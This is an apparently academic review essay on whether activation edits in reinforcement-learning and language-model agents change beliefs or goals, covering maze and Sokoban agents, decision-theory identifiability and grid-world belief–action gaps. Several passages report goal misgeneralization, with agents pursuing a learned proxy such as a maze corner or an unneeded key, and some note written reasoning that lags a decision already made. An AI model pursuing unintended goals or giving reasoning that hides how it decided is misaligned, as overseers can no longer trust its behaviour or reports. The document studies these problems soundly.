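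On their definition, an agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in a new environment and its path looks more like the pursuit of some other goal than like a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They checked the definition on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The calculated probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was over 0.999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route.

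The goal-directed agents in this calculation know where everything is and make only random errors. So a mouse that wanted the cheese but mistakenly believed it was in the corner would count as wanting the corner. Yet Langosco and colleagues introduce the problem with an agent that was trained to collect a coin and "might not recognize the coin" when it is somewhere new. That sounds more like a mistake about the world than a different goal.

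Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to get there. Perhaps its goal was to reach yellow things, or perhaps its goal was to reach the object from its training and it believed the gem was that object.

More varied training doesn't settle the matter either. In a platform game where the coin had always been at the far end, placing it randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it. This could have corrected either the agent's goal or a failure to recognise the coin.

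Researchers also cannot simply look up the goal in the network's estimates of value. The training method they used adds a second output, called the critic, which predicts future reward. In the platform game, the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin's presence did not discernibly change them. When the researchers let the agent walk through that wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, leaving behind the place the critic rated highest. The critic and the part of the network that chose the moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

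### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. This network was less fixed on the corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged at some junction, the mouse reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time, and was more likely to reach it when it was near. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although the mouse had to go around walls.

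About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid whose entries correspond roughly to places in the picture. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels had high activations where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with the ones from a run on another maze, which is an interchange intervention. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the junction changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels' effect is stronger than the 40 per cent suggests, because a new cheese position often calls for the same turn.

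They also edited the network by hand. Setting just one of that layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, in a single channel, often sent the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze, even when there was real cheese elsewhere. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the moves along the direct route to a target square. On 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11.

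These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a probability of 0.695 for each move gives the mouse less than a 3 per cent chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move (0.695¹⁰ ≈ 0.026), though it may still get there after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of registering the cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe these edits as acting on goals. They write of the network's "internal motivational API" and conclude that they steered which goals it pursued. But one of their own experiments suggests that an edit can instead affect whether the mouse sees the cheese. They recorded the activations for a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. In an appendix they report that this often had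 the same effect as hiding the cheese, and say that it probably "removes the ability to see cheese" at that place. If so, the mouse's goal of reaching the cheese may not have changed.

In a few mazes, though, the intervention didn't have the same effect as hiding the cheese. There is a similar doubt about a second vector, which drew the mouse towards the top right corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to that corner. But they obtained it by comparing a maze that had an open path to the extreme corner with one that didn't, so it might instead make the network register a path that doesn't exist.

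### Plans in a box-pushing game

The maze experiments are several years old. Versions of the maze are still in use, including Cheese in the Corner in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), but some of the most detailed work on agents' internals now uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

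In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decoded a plan from a Sokoban agent's activations. For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to mark the short route's squares as ones the agent would never use and the first step of the long route as planned.

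After the edits, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the agent's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's. In the examples the researchers show, the rest of the decoded plan changed to fit the edit, so the edit seems to have done more than force a single move.

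Probes may not be necessary to find the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels hold it in a network of the same design. Each channel stands for a direction, and a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. Editing the channels for planned movements produced the intended move 88 per cent of the time. They also found weights that extend a path from square to square as the game's moves allow, which resembles knowledge of the rules.

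We can decode an agent's plan without knowing whether the plan consists of beliefs. Bush and colleagues describe the decoded states both as predictions of what the agent and the boxes will do and as the agent's plan. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to estimates of how good each move is. Targets raise these activations and walls lower them. A low activation on a square may therefore reflect a wall that blocks the route or a more attractive route elsewhere, and we can't tell which from the activation alone.

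An agent can seem to have a preference without storing a value for it. Each step in Sokoban slightly reduces the reward, and the agent generally takes shorter routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path activations don't record a route's length. The path grows from both the box and the target, and the agent tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. Someone who watched only the agent's moves might think it wants to save steps, even though its plan doesn't store that preference.

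### Two corridors

The difficulty is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose an agent has to choose between a left and a right corridor, and the prize is in one of them. The value of entering a corridor is the probability that the prize is there, multiplied by what the prize would be worth to the agent if it found it there. Before an edit, the left corridor has a value of 1.0 and the right 0.5, so the agent goes left. After the edit the values are 0.5 and 1.0, and it goes right. At least two accounts of the edit fit these values exactly:

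| | Probability (left, right) | Worth (left, right) | Value (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A, before | 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 1 | 1.0, 0.5 |
| Reading A, after | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 1.0 |
| Reading B, before | 2/3, 1/3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.0, 0.5 |
| Reading B, after | 1/3, 2/3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.0 |

On reading A, the agent always thinks the two corridors are equally likely to contain the prize, and the edit changes where it would prefer to find it. On reading B, the agent doesn't care where it finds the prize, and the edit changes where it expects to find it. A researcher who could decode only the values would get the same numbers on both readings, and the agent would make the same choices.

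The activations in Mini and colleagues' 11 channels follow the position of the cheese, which is some evidence for reading B. But this doesn't show that they represent where the cheese is, because the place with the cheese was always the place to go during training, so an activation that marked either would have marked both.

Calling a change in behavior a new preference can hide the possibility that it comes from a new belief. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) trains a network only to reach a goal in a small grid with two routes, then edits the network's activations to make it take one of them. The paper describes this as introducing a route preference after training. That may be right, but an agent that believed the other route was blocked would also change its route, without having a new preference.

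### Changing beliefs and preserving every choice

The two corridors are a special case of a general result about what economists call state-dependent utility, where the value of an outcome depends on how the world turns out. For example, suppose a football fan chooses to receive £10 if her team loses rather than £10 if it wins. She may expect it to lose, or she may think it likely to win but value the money more as a consolation.

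Let s be a possible state of the world, such as the prize being on the left. Let b(s) be the agent's probability for s, and u(s,a) the worth of taking action a if s is the case. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ b(s)u(s,a)

Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state, and define new probabilities and utilities:

b′(s) = b(s)k(s)/Z, where Z = Σ b(s)k(s)

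u′(s,a) = u(s,a)/k(s)

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we calculate the new value of an action, k(s) cancels:

V′(a) = Σ b′(s)u′(s,a) = V(a)/Z

Z is the same for every action, so dividing by it can't change which action is best, and an agent with the new beliefs and utilities makes the same choices as the old one. In the corridors, k = (4/3, 2/3) turns reading A into reading B before the edit, and k = (2/3, 4/3) does so afterwards. Z is 1 in both cases, so the values match too.

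Giving the agent evidence doesn't help distinguish the two readings. Suppose it hears a squeak that is more likely if the prize is on the right. On either reading, it multiplies its probability for each state by how likely the squeak would be in that state, so the factor k(s) stays where it was and still cancels. The test of letting the agent reach the end of the wrong corridor, which could expose a desire for a coin, also fails here because the agent is looking for the same prize on both readings. Either way, it will turn round and try the other corridor.

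The usual solution is to assume that an outcome's value doesn't depend on the state. Leonard Savage's classic method of deriving probabilities from choices relies on this kind of assumption. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives conditions under which, without the assumption, a person's choices fit expected utility with more than one set of probabilities. It then offers an economic reason for picking one of these sets. If we assumed that a prize is worth the same in either corridor, we could accept reading B at once. That assumption is reasonable for money and most prizes but bad for the mouse, because Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that the mouse may value the top right corner for its own sake.

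The result also depends on the agent maximising expected utility. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that, for some agents that follow other decision rules when probabilities are uncertain, one can often work out both beliefs and utilities uniquely. To apply this to a network, a researcher would first have to establish which of these rules the network follows, and nobody has done that for the mouse.

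### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

So far both readings have treated the agent as rational. Dropping that assumption makes things worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent's behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward function:

π = p(R)

The reward function R specifies what is worth having, and the planner p turns R into the behaviour π, including any mistakes. An agent's false beliefs would presumably belong to the planner. If the planner can be anything, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. A mouse that always goes to the corner might want to be there and be good at reaching it, or it might equally want to avoid the corner and be extremely bad at doing so.

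Most people would reject the second account because it is so contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity isn't enough to identify the true account. Some absurd explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the agent is perfectly rational and its only goal is to do exactly what it does. In another, both parts are reversed, so the agent tries to do as badly as possible by the opposite standard. In a third, the agent has no goals and a planner that just produces its behaviour. A realistic account of a person, with ordinary wants and particular biases, is likely to be more complicated than these. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone inferring preferences must add assumptions that can't be derived from the behaviour.

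Their theorem is about behaviour, and a researcher with access to the activations knows much more than what the mouse did. But the activations aren't labelled, so the researcher still has to decide whether channel 55 belongs to the planner or to the reward function, which is the question the edit was supposed to answer.

### Representations that describe and direct at once

The agent's representation of the cheese may be neither a belief nor a goal. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) argues that some representations are meant to fit the world while the world is also meant to fit them. She names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

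Millikan's first example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call brings the chicks to the food, so it is directive, with a content like "come here and eat". It does them good only if there is food there, so it is also descriptive, with a content like "there is food here". Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to the chick's action, without the chick first forming a belief about the food and then consulting its desire to eat to work out what to do.

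Millikan considers representations like the call more primitive than beliefs or desires, so the call should not be thought of as a combination of the two. Pure descriptions and pure goals are useless to an animal until it can combine facts with goals, which requires some capacity for practical reasoning.

Another of Millikan's examples closely resembles the mouse. Bees dance to show each other where nectar is, and there is evidence that a bee that follows the dance marks the place on an inner map. Millikan says that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, the mark both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee to it. Similarly, a high activation in channel 55 could mean both "the cheese is here" and "go here". On this third reading, the question of whether Mini and colleagues changed a belief or a goal has no answer, because a single state in the mouse did a simpler version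 of both jobs.

The mouse uses the mark with some flexibility. The same marked place requires different turns in different mazes, so the network must combine the mark with information about the walls. This is more flexible than the chick's response to the call, but only the route varies, and the destination is always the marked place. Millikan's bee could be just as good at finding its way around obstacles.

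Human intentions are probably another example, in Millikan's view. If you intend to go to the dentist on Tuesday, the intention leads you to go, and it also represents that you will be busy then, so you can plan around it. The decoded plans in Sokoban fit this description, and Bush and colleagues call them predictions as well as plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found some sign that the network plans around them. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second move in separate channels until the first box has gone through.

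This possibility is easy to overlook. Ward (2026) complains that philosophers mostly discuss representations of how the world is, such as an edge detector in the visual system, although neuroscientists also attribute contents like motor commands and error signals to brain states. The method used to find a state can encourage the same habit, because a probe for the cheese's position can only return a position, whatever else the state does.

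### Changing the goal and repeating the edit

Researchers can also separate these readings by reversing the goal, as in the stricter umbrella test. They make an edit while the agent is seeking the cheese, then make the same edit while it is avoiding the cheese. If the edit changes a belief, the agent should move in the opposite direction the second time.

Under reading B, the agent might instead have to avoid the prize, with finding it in either corridor worth −1.5. Before the edit, its probabilities are 2/3 for the left corridor and 1/3 for the right, so the corridors have values of −1.0 and −0.5, and it goes right. The edit swaps these values, so the agent goes left. When the agent was seeking the prize, the same edit switched its choice from left to right.

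On reading A, the probabilities stay at 1/2 each. If the new goal replaces the old worths, including the edited ones, the edit has no effect. If the edit instead adds 1 to the worth of the right corridor and subtracts 1 from that of the left, as before, the worths become −2.5 for the left and −0.5 for the right. The values are then −1.25 and −0.25, so the agent is still drawn to the right.

| What the edit changed | Effect when seeking the prize | Effect when avoiding the prize |
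|---|---|---|
| Belief about where the prize is | Towards the right | Towards the left |
| Worth of finding the prize on the right | Towards the right | Towards the right, or none |
| A mark that describes and directs | Towards the right | Towards the right, or none |

The last two rows are the same, so separating them takes a further test that changes the facts and keeps the goal. If the agent can see the prize on the left, a preference for finding it on the right shouldn't affect where it goes. A mark of Millikan's kind, which leads straight to action, might still draw it to the right. Mini and colleagues' mouse often walked to an edited spot when there was real cheese elsewhere, which counts against the idea that the edit only made cheese in that spot more valuable. The result is compatible with a false belief, a mark of Millikan's kind, or a desire for the place itself.

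Even a clear reversal would not strictly rule out reading A. By the formula above, a defender could always keep the agent's probabilities fixed and say that the edit multiplied its utilities for both seeking and avoiding by the factor k(s). But k(s) would then depend only on where the prize is, and it would apply in the same way to every goal the agent was ever given. Such a factor functions as a probability, and calling it part of the agent's tastes seems only to change the label.

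The test assumes that the researcher has changed the goal and nothing else. This is an added assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. It is much weaker than assuming that the agent is rational, and researchers can partly check it by testing whether, without any edit, an agent told to avoid the prize avoids it wherever it is, including in mazes unlike those in its training.

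### Why the mouse can't take this test

The mouse receives a picture of the maze but no input for a goal, and it learned from a single reward, so a researcher can't instruct it to avoid the cheese. A researcher could retrain it with a penalty for reaching the cheese, but retraining changes the weights, so channel 55 might then track something else, or later layers might use it differently. If an edit to the channel had the opposite effect after retraining, that might show only that the researcher had built a second network in which the channel works differently.

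The mouse sometimes heads for the corner instead of the cheese, but this second goal can't serve for the test, because neither goal gives the mouse a reason to avoid cheese. When it is heading for the corner, a belief about the cheese should make no difference, and neither should a mark that it is ignoring. The Sokoban agents have the same limitation, since they only learned to put boxes on targets.

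If an agent has only ever had one goal, training doesn't require it to represent facts separately from worth. It only needs a good estimate for each move, which in the corridors is the product of the two. A network could learn this product directly without representing either factor. It might still represent them separately if that were easier to learn, but good performance on one goal is no evidence that it does.

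The natural next step would be to train an agent on both tasks from the start, like the proposed Othello network that learns from games played to win and games played to lose. The colour of the floor could show whether cheese brings a reward or a penalty in each maze. If a channel tracked the cheese on both colours, editing that channel in the same way should attract the mouse on one colour and repel it on the other.

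Even then, the network might have learned two separate marks, one for approaching and one for avoiding, that happen to share a channel. A third task would help rule this out. For example, the researcher could briefly train the mouse to stop two squares short of the cheese, without changing the earlier layers, and see whether the old edit moved its stopping place. Marks specific to approaching and avoiding would be unlikely to help with this new task.

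Some existing agents come closer to what the test requires because they receive their goal as a separate input. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses such agents in mazes and alters the representation of the goal separately from the observation of the agent's own situation. However, every goal is a place to reach, so none gives the agent a reason to avoid anything.

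Separate inputs don't guarantee separate roles either. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that is drawn to places whose internal representation resembles that of its goal. It headed for the nearest such region even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. Because the resemblance attracts the agent, a researcher could draw it to a room by editing the representation of either the room or the goal. The first edit would look like a mistake about the room and the second like a new goal, but both could produce the same resemblance and therefore the same attraction.

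Language-model agents are easier to give a new goal, because a researcher can write one in the prompt. But an edit to the agent's activations has to change what the agent does under one goal before it is useful to repeat the edit under another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that copying in activations from a run with the goal or the agent in a different place changed none of 456 actions.

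## Grid-world agents whose decoded state and actions diverge

The agent whose 456 actions stayed the same was gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, moving through text mazes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues showed it the whole square grid at every step, with one symbol per cell for walls, open cells, the goal and the agent itself. The model therefore never had to remember anything or guess the layout. At each step, it wrote out some reasoning and then answered with up, down, left or right.

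This makes its wrong moves hard to explain. The agent might have represented the grid incorrectly, aimed for somewhere other than the goal, or had the right information and failed to act on it.

### A coarse map and a useless key

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe on the activations of the last three prompt tokens to classify what was in a cell, given its coordinates. Applying the probe to every cell produced what they call a cognitive map. A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. On 11-by-11 grids it classified 75.7 per cent correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The maps usually marked the true cells of the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring cells and showed walls poorly.

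The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been right if the map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures come from a poor representation of the grid, not from a lack of direction towards the goal.

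Some of those matches would occur by chance. In an open grid with the goal up and to the left, both up and left are optimal, so any given move would be optimal nearly half the time on a map with the goal in a random place. The match rate in fairly open grids was well above that, at 88.4 per cent. The rate was 37.4 per cent in mazes without loops, where only one move from each cell is optimal.

A bigger problem is that the real grid fits the agent's moves better than the decoded map does. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of moves were optimal in the real grid. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the map, between 61 and 87 per cent, depending on grid size, were optimal in the real grid. If the agent had been acting on the decoded map, we would expect the map to fit better, so the agent must have had information about the grid that the probe missed. The researchers attribute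 the mismatch to using only the most probable cell for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidates, the map's fit rose above that of the real grid. But part of this rise is automatic, because extra candidates give more moves a chance to count as optimal.

The agent also sometimes picked up keys it did not need. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids with no key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent).

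Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicts with an association from training, since keys in games usually mean progress. This association could give the agent a desire for the key or a mistaken belief that it will need the key. One test would be to ask the agent whether the grid contains a door. If it answers no and still heads for the key, a mistake about the door is a less likely explanation. The pull towards the key may be weak, though, because more than 97 per cent of moves in the grids without a door were optimal, and a random wrong move would often lead towards the key.

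The failed edits mentioned earlier changed one layer at a time. When the researchers copied activations across all layers at once, the action always changed, but this doesn't identify a state that the model uses as its record of where things are. Copying every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and copying every layer at the token just before the answer more or less copies the answer.

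### Splitting regret in two

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the three kinds of failure separately. The team, which included several of the same researchers, used the same model on a 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. Each of the 142 possible states consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open.

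They estimated the agent's belief about its state with three probes, one each for position, key and door. For each valid state s, they multiplied the probabilities from the three probes, then rescaled the products to sum to 1 over the valid states. The result is a credence q(s) for each state.

To estimate values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from what it does. Let v(s,a) be the value of the state that move a leads to from s. The model of the agent is:

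P(a | s) = exp(v(s,a)) / Σ exp(v(s,a′))

The sum runs over the four possible moves a′, and moves that lead to more valuable states are more probable. The researchers calculated each state's value as a weighted sum of the model's activations in that state, and adjusted the weights to maximize the probability of the agent's actual moves.

The regret of a move is the value it gives up compared with the best move from that state. Averaging over the states the agent might be in gives the expected regret, Δ, which splits exactly into two parts:

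Δ = R + I

R = max Σ q(s)v(s,a′) − Σ q(s)v(s,a)

I = Σ q(s) max v(s,a′) − max Σ q(s)v(s,a′)

Here a is the move the agent made, and each maximum is over the moves a′. R is the belief–action gap, or how much worse the agent's move was than the best single move given its uncertainty. I is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent would gain on average by learning its exact state before choosing.

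Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.6 that the agent is on square A and 0.4 that it is on square B, and only two moves matter:

| | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| On square A (0.6) | 5 | 1 |
| On square B (0.4) | 0 | 4 |
| Expected value | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The agent goes right, which yields 2.2 on average. Going up would have yielded 3.0, so R, the regret from not taking the best bet, is 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8. If the agent had known its position, it would have gone up from A and right from B, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6. I, the regret from not knowing the square, is therefore 4.6 − 3.0 = 1.6. The total regret, Δ, is 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4.

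The researchers applied this to 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They measured each quantity twice, once using a move they forced the model to make before it reasoned and once using the move it made afterwards. The table also gives results for the 762 decisions in states absent from the probes' training data. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread.

| | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | New states, before | New states, after |
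|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a better idea of its state. The gap also narrowed from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right both times. But nearly all of those decisions seem to have been made in states the probes were trained on, since 2,432 of the 3,194 decisions were in such states and the position probe was rarely exactly right about new ones.

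### A narrower gap or a blurrier probe

The same pattern can appear when the probe changes but the agent, including its move and values, stays the same. In the example above, suppose an earlier probe had given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Going up would then have an expected value of 4.5 and going right 1.3, so R would be 3.2 and I would be 0.4. Replacing that probe with the blurrier one from the example lowers R from 3.2 to 0.8, raises I from 0.4 to 1.6 and lowers Δ from 3.6 to 2.4.

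The real probes did become less accurate. In new states, the position probe found the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. Its best guess was within one step of the right cell 95.5 per cent of the time before and 60.8 per cent afterwards. A blurrier probe doesn't always reduce R, because when a move already agrees with a sharp belief there is no gap to reduce. Recalculating R with the earlier probe, while keeping the later moves and values fixed, would show how much of the fall in R the blurrier probe explains.

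It is also odd to attribute so much uncertainty to an agent that can see its own position. When the researchers asked the model directly in 15 matched states whether neighbouring cells were walls, it was right every time. The corresponding probes were right between 73 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. The spread in q(s) may therefore come mostly from the probes. In that case I would measure how much the researchers would gain from knowing what the agent already knew.

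The values raise a different problem, because the researchers fitted them to the moves of the agent whose consistency they wanted to measure. Suppose the agent misreads one part of the grid and keeps walking into a wall there. Each blocked move leaves it on the same square, so the fitting procedure will tend to raise the value of staying there, and the repeated mistake will look like a preference. The vector for each state joins the activations of three tokens and has 8,640 entries, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can fit almost any set of values for 142 states. The maze case showed that we can't infer both an agent's beliefs and its values from its choices alone. Decoding the beliefs separately rules out some of the possible combinations, but only if the probe recovers the belief that guided the move.

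The fitted values also predict the agent's behaviour poorly. In new states, they predicted its actual move 29.2 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. R may therefore measure the distance between the agent and a bad model of its values. The improvement after reasoning could also mean that those moves were easier to model. The researchers fitted the two value functions separately, so their units of value aren't necessarily comparable. However, they found that R still fell when they changed how strongly the model of the agent favoured the better moves.

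In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value function to the moves an ideal planner would make instead of the agent's own moves, and its accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves well, which is some evidence that the agent had better information than its behaviour suggests. But an ideal planner is easier to predict than an agent whose moves are partly random, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent ever worked out the better ranking.

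The clearest examples of a gap are three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked whether that direction was blocked, the model correctly answered that it was. But they asked in a separate run, and the question may have prompted the model to check a cell it had ignored when moving, just as a question about the pupils might have made Hess's subjects notice them.

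### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the choice developed in 1,276 decisions by stopping the model at points during its reasoning and forcing it to choose. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where they could also find a commitment in the text, the preference almost always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

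Larger models also sometimes settle on an answer early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often decode the final answers that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b would give to multiple-choice questions long before the written reasoning revealed them. This was much more common for questions that mainly needed recall than for hard scientific problems, where the decoded answer became more accurate as the reasoning went on.

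If the grid agent's beliefs about the grid were driving changes in its preferred move, the two should change together. To check, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked the model whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. In 66 of the 161 cases where the preference changed from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

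This suggests that mistakes about the immediate surroundings cause few of the changes. Other mistaken beliefs could still be a cause, because an agent can know which neighbouring cells are walls and be wrong about which route is shorter. None of the six questions tests beliefs about which route is shorter, which probably matter most in a maze.

### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

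To find something that would change the move, the researchers then took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave the second decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they attached, and the original move only 0.13 to 0.16.

A single added sentence could also change the model's preferred move. The researchers inserted a line stating that, on another look at the grid, the correct move was the model's second choice. This line always switched the preference to the named move when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

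These edits show that the model relies on its written reasoning, but they don't edit a belief about the grid. The added sentence names a move without describing walls or doors, so it may work like an instruction. To edit a belief, the sentence would have to describe the grid, for example "there is a wall to the right", and leave the model to choose a move.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) came closer to this with agents that manage computer files. The agents had to archive every unlocked log file without touching the locked ones. Some messages indicated that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agents had to work this out from earlier messages. When the researchers gave an agent reasoning written for a history that differed in a single lock, it acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. This looks more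 like the effect of a false belief, although such reasoning may also state which file to move.

Knowing the state wasn't enough to make these agents follow the rule either. Qwen3-8B broke it in 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it didn't reason, and in 2.3 per cent or fewer when it did. Replacing the reasoning with an accurate table of the locks didn't produce the same benefit. Without reasoning, the model's actions also depended on different parts of the prompt from its answers about the locks, so changing an answer might not have changed the action.

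Okcu and colleagues had much less success when they edited activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning and then forced an answer. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with the matching part from a run that favoured another move never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations at those 12 tokens, in the best layer they tried, produced it in 20.8 per cent of cases.

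This result doesn't show that the agent had a belief about its state and ignored it. Okcu and colleagues chose these tokens because a probe could read from them how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one move over the others. That strength doesn't determine which move the agent will make, and neither the strength nor the choice of move is a belief about the grid. The model also still had access to the grid and all its earlier reasoning, which would have contained other evidence for the original move. The researchers conclude only that the edits they tried don't reliably control the action.

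*STAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. Information about the robot's target was easy to decode, but copying in activations for a different target had little effect on the robot's movements. The paper's conclusion is similarly cautious because the test covered only 100 examples and one layer.

### Belief dominance in Llama and Gemma

Editing activations had a more consistent effect in a study of larger models. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) report that belief formation "causally drives" what Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B do. They were testing for one of several proposed indicators of consciousness, which requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions based on them. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

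They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input, and an action as the model's final answer. Suppose the model is told that the capital of France is New York and then asked what the capital is. The competing beliefs are the representations of Paris and New York, and the action is whichever city it names after some reasoning.

To measure the strength of a belief, the researchers take the activations at one token and one layer and insert them into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They repeat the insertion at several layers of the second run. If the model mentions Paris in any of the resulting texts, Paris scores 1 for that token and layer, and otherwise 0. The belief's dominance is its average score over all combinations of token and layer in the reasoning. If Paris scored 1 for 90 of 200 combinations and New York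 for 30, their dominance would be 0.45 and 0.15, a difference of 0.30 in favour of Paris.

The researchers tested whether this difference changed with the prompt. The table gives the median difference for factual questions. Positive values indicate a preference for the true answer over the false one.

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the false answer without asserting it | 0.34 | 0.49 |
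| Asserts the false answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributes it to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributes it to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Asserts it, and tells the model to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Asserts it, and tells the model to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

An encyclopedia moved both models further towards the false answer than a Reddit post did, as one would expect of a belief that responds to the quality of the evidence. The effects were weaker in a second task, where the models had to decide what a pronoun referred to, such as "it" in a sentence about a bee and a flower.

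The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret as changes of belief. An instruction to treat the user as authoritative is a reason to give the user's answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is true. A person who followed it would prepare to say "New York" while still believing that the capital is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that dominance depended on this instruction, so their measure may track the answer the model is preparing to give. The measure also decodes a concept rather than a proposition, and a model has to represent New York even when it is rejecting the claim about New York.

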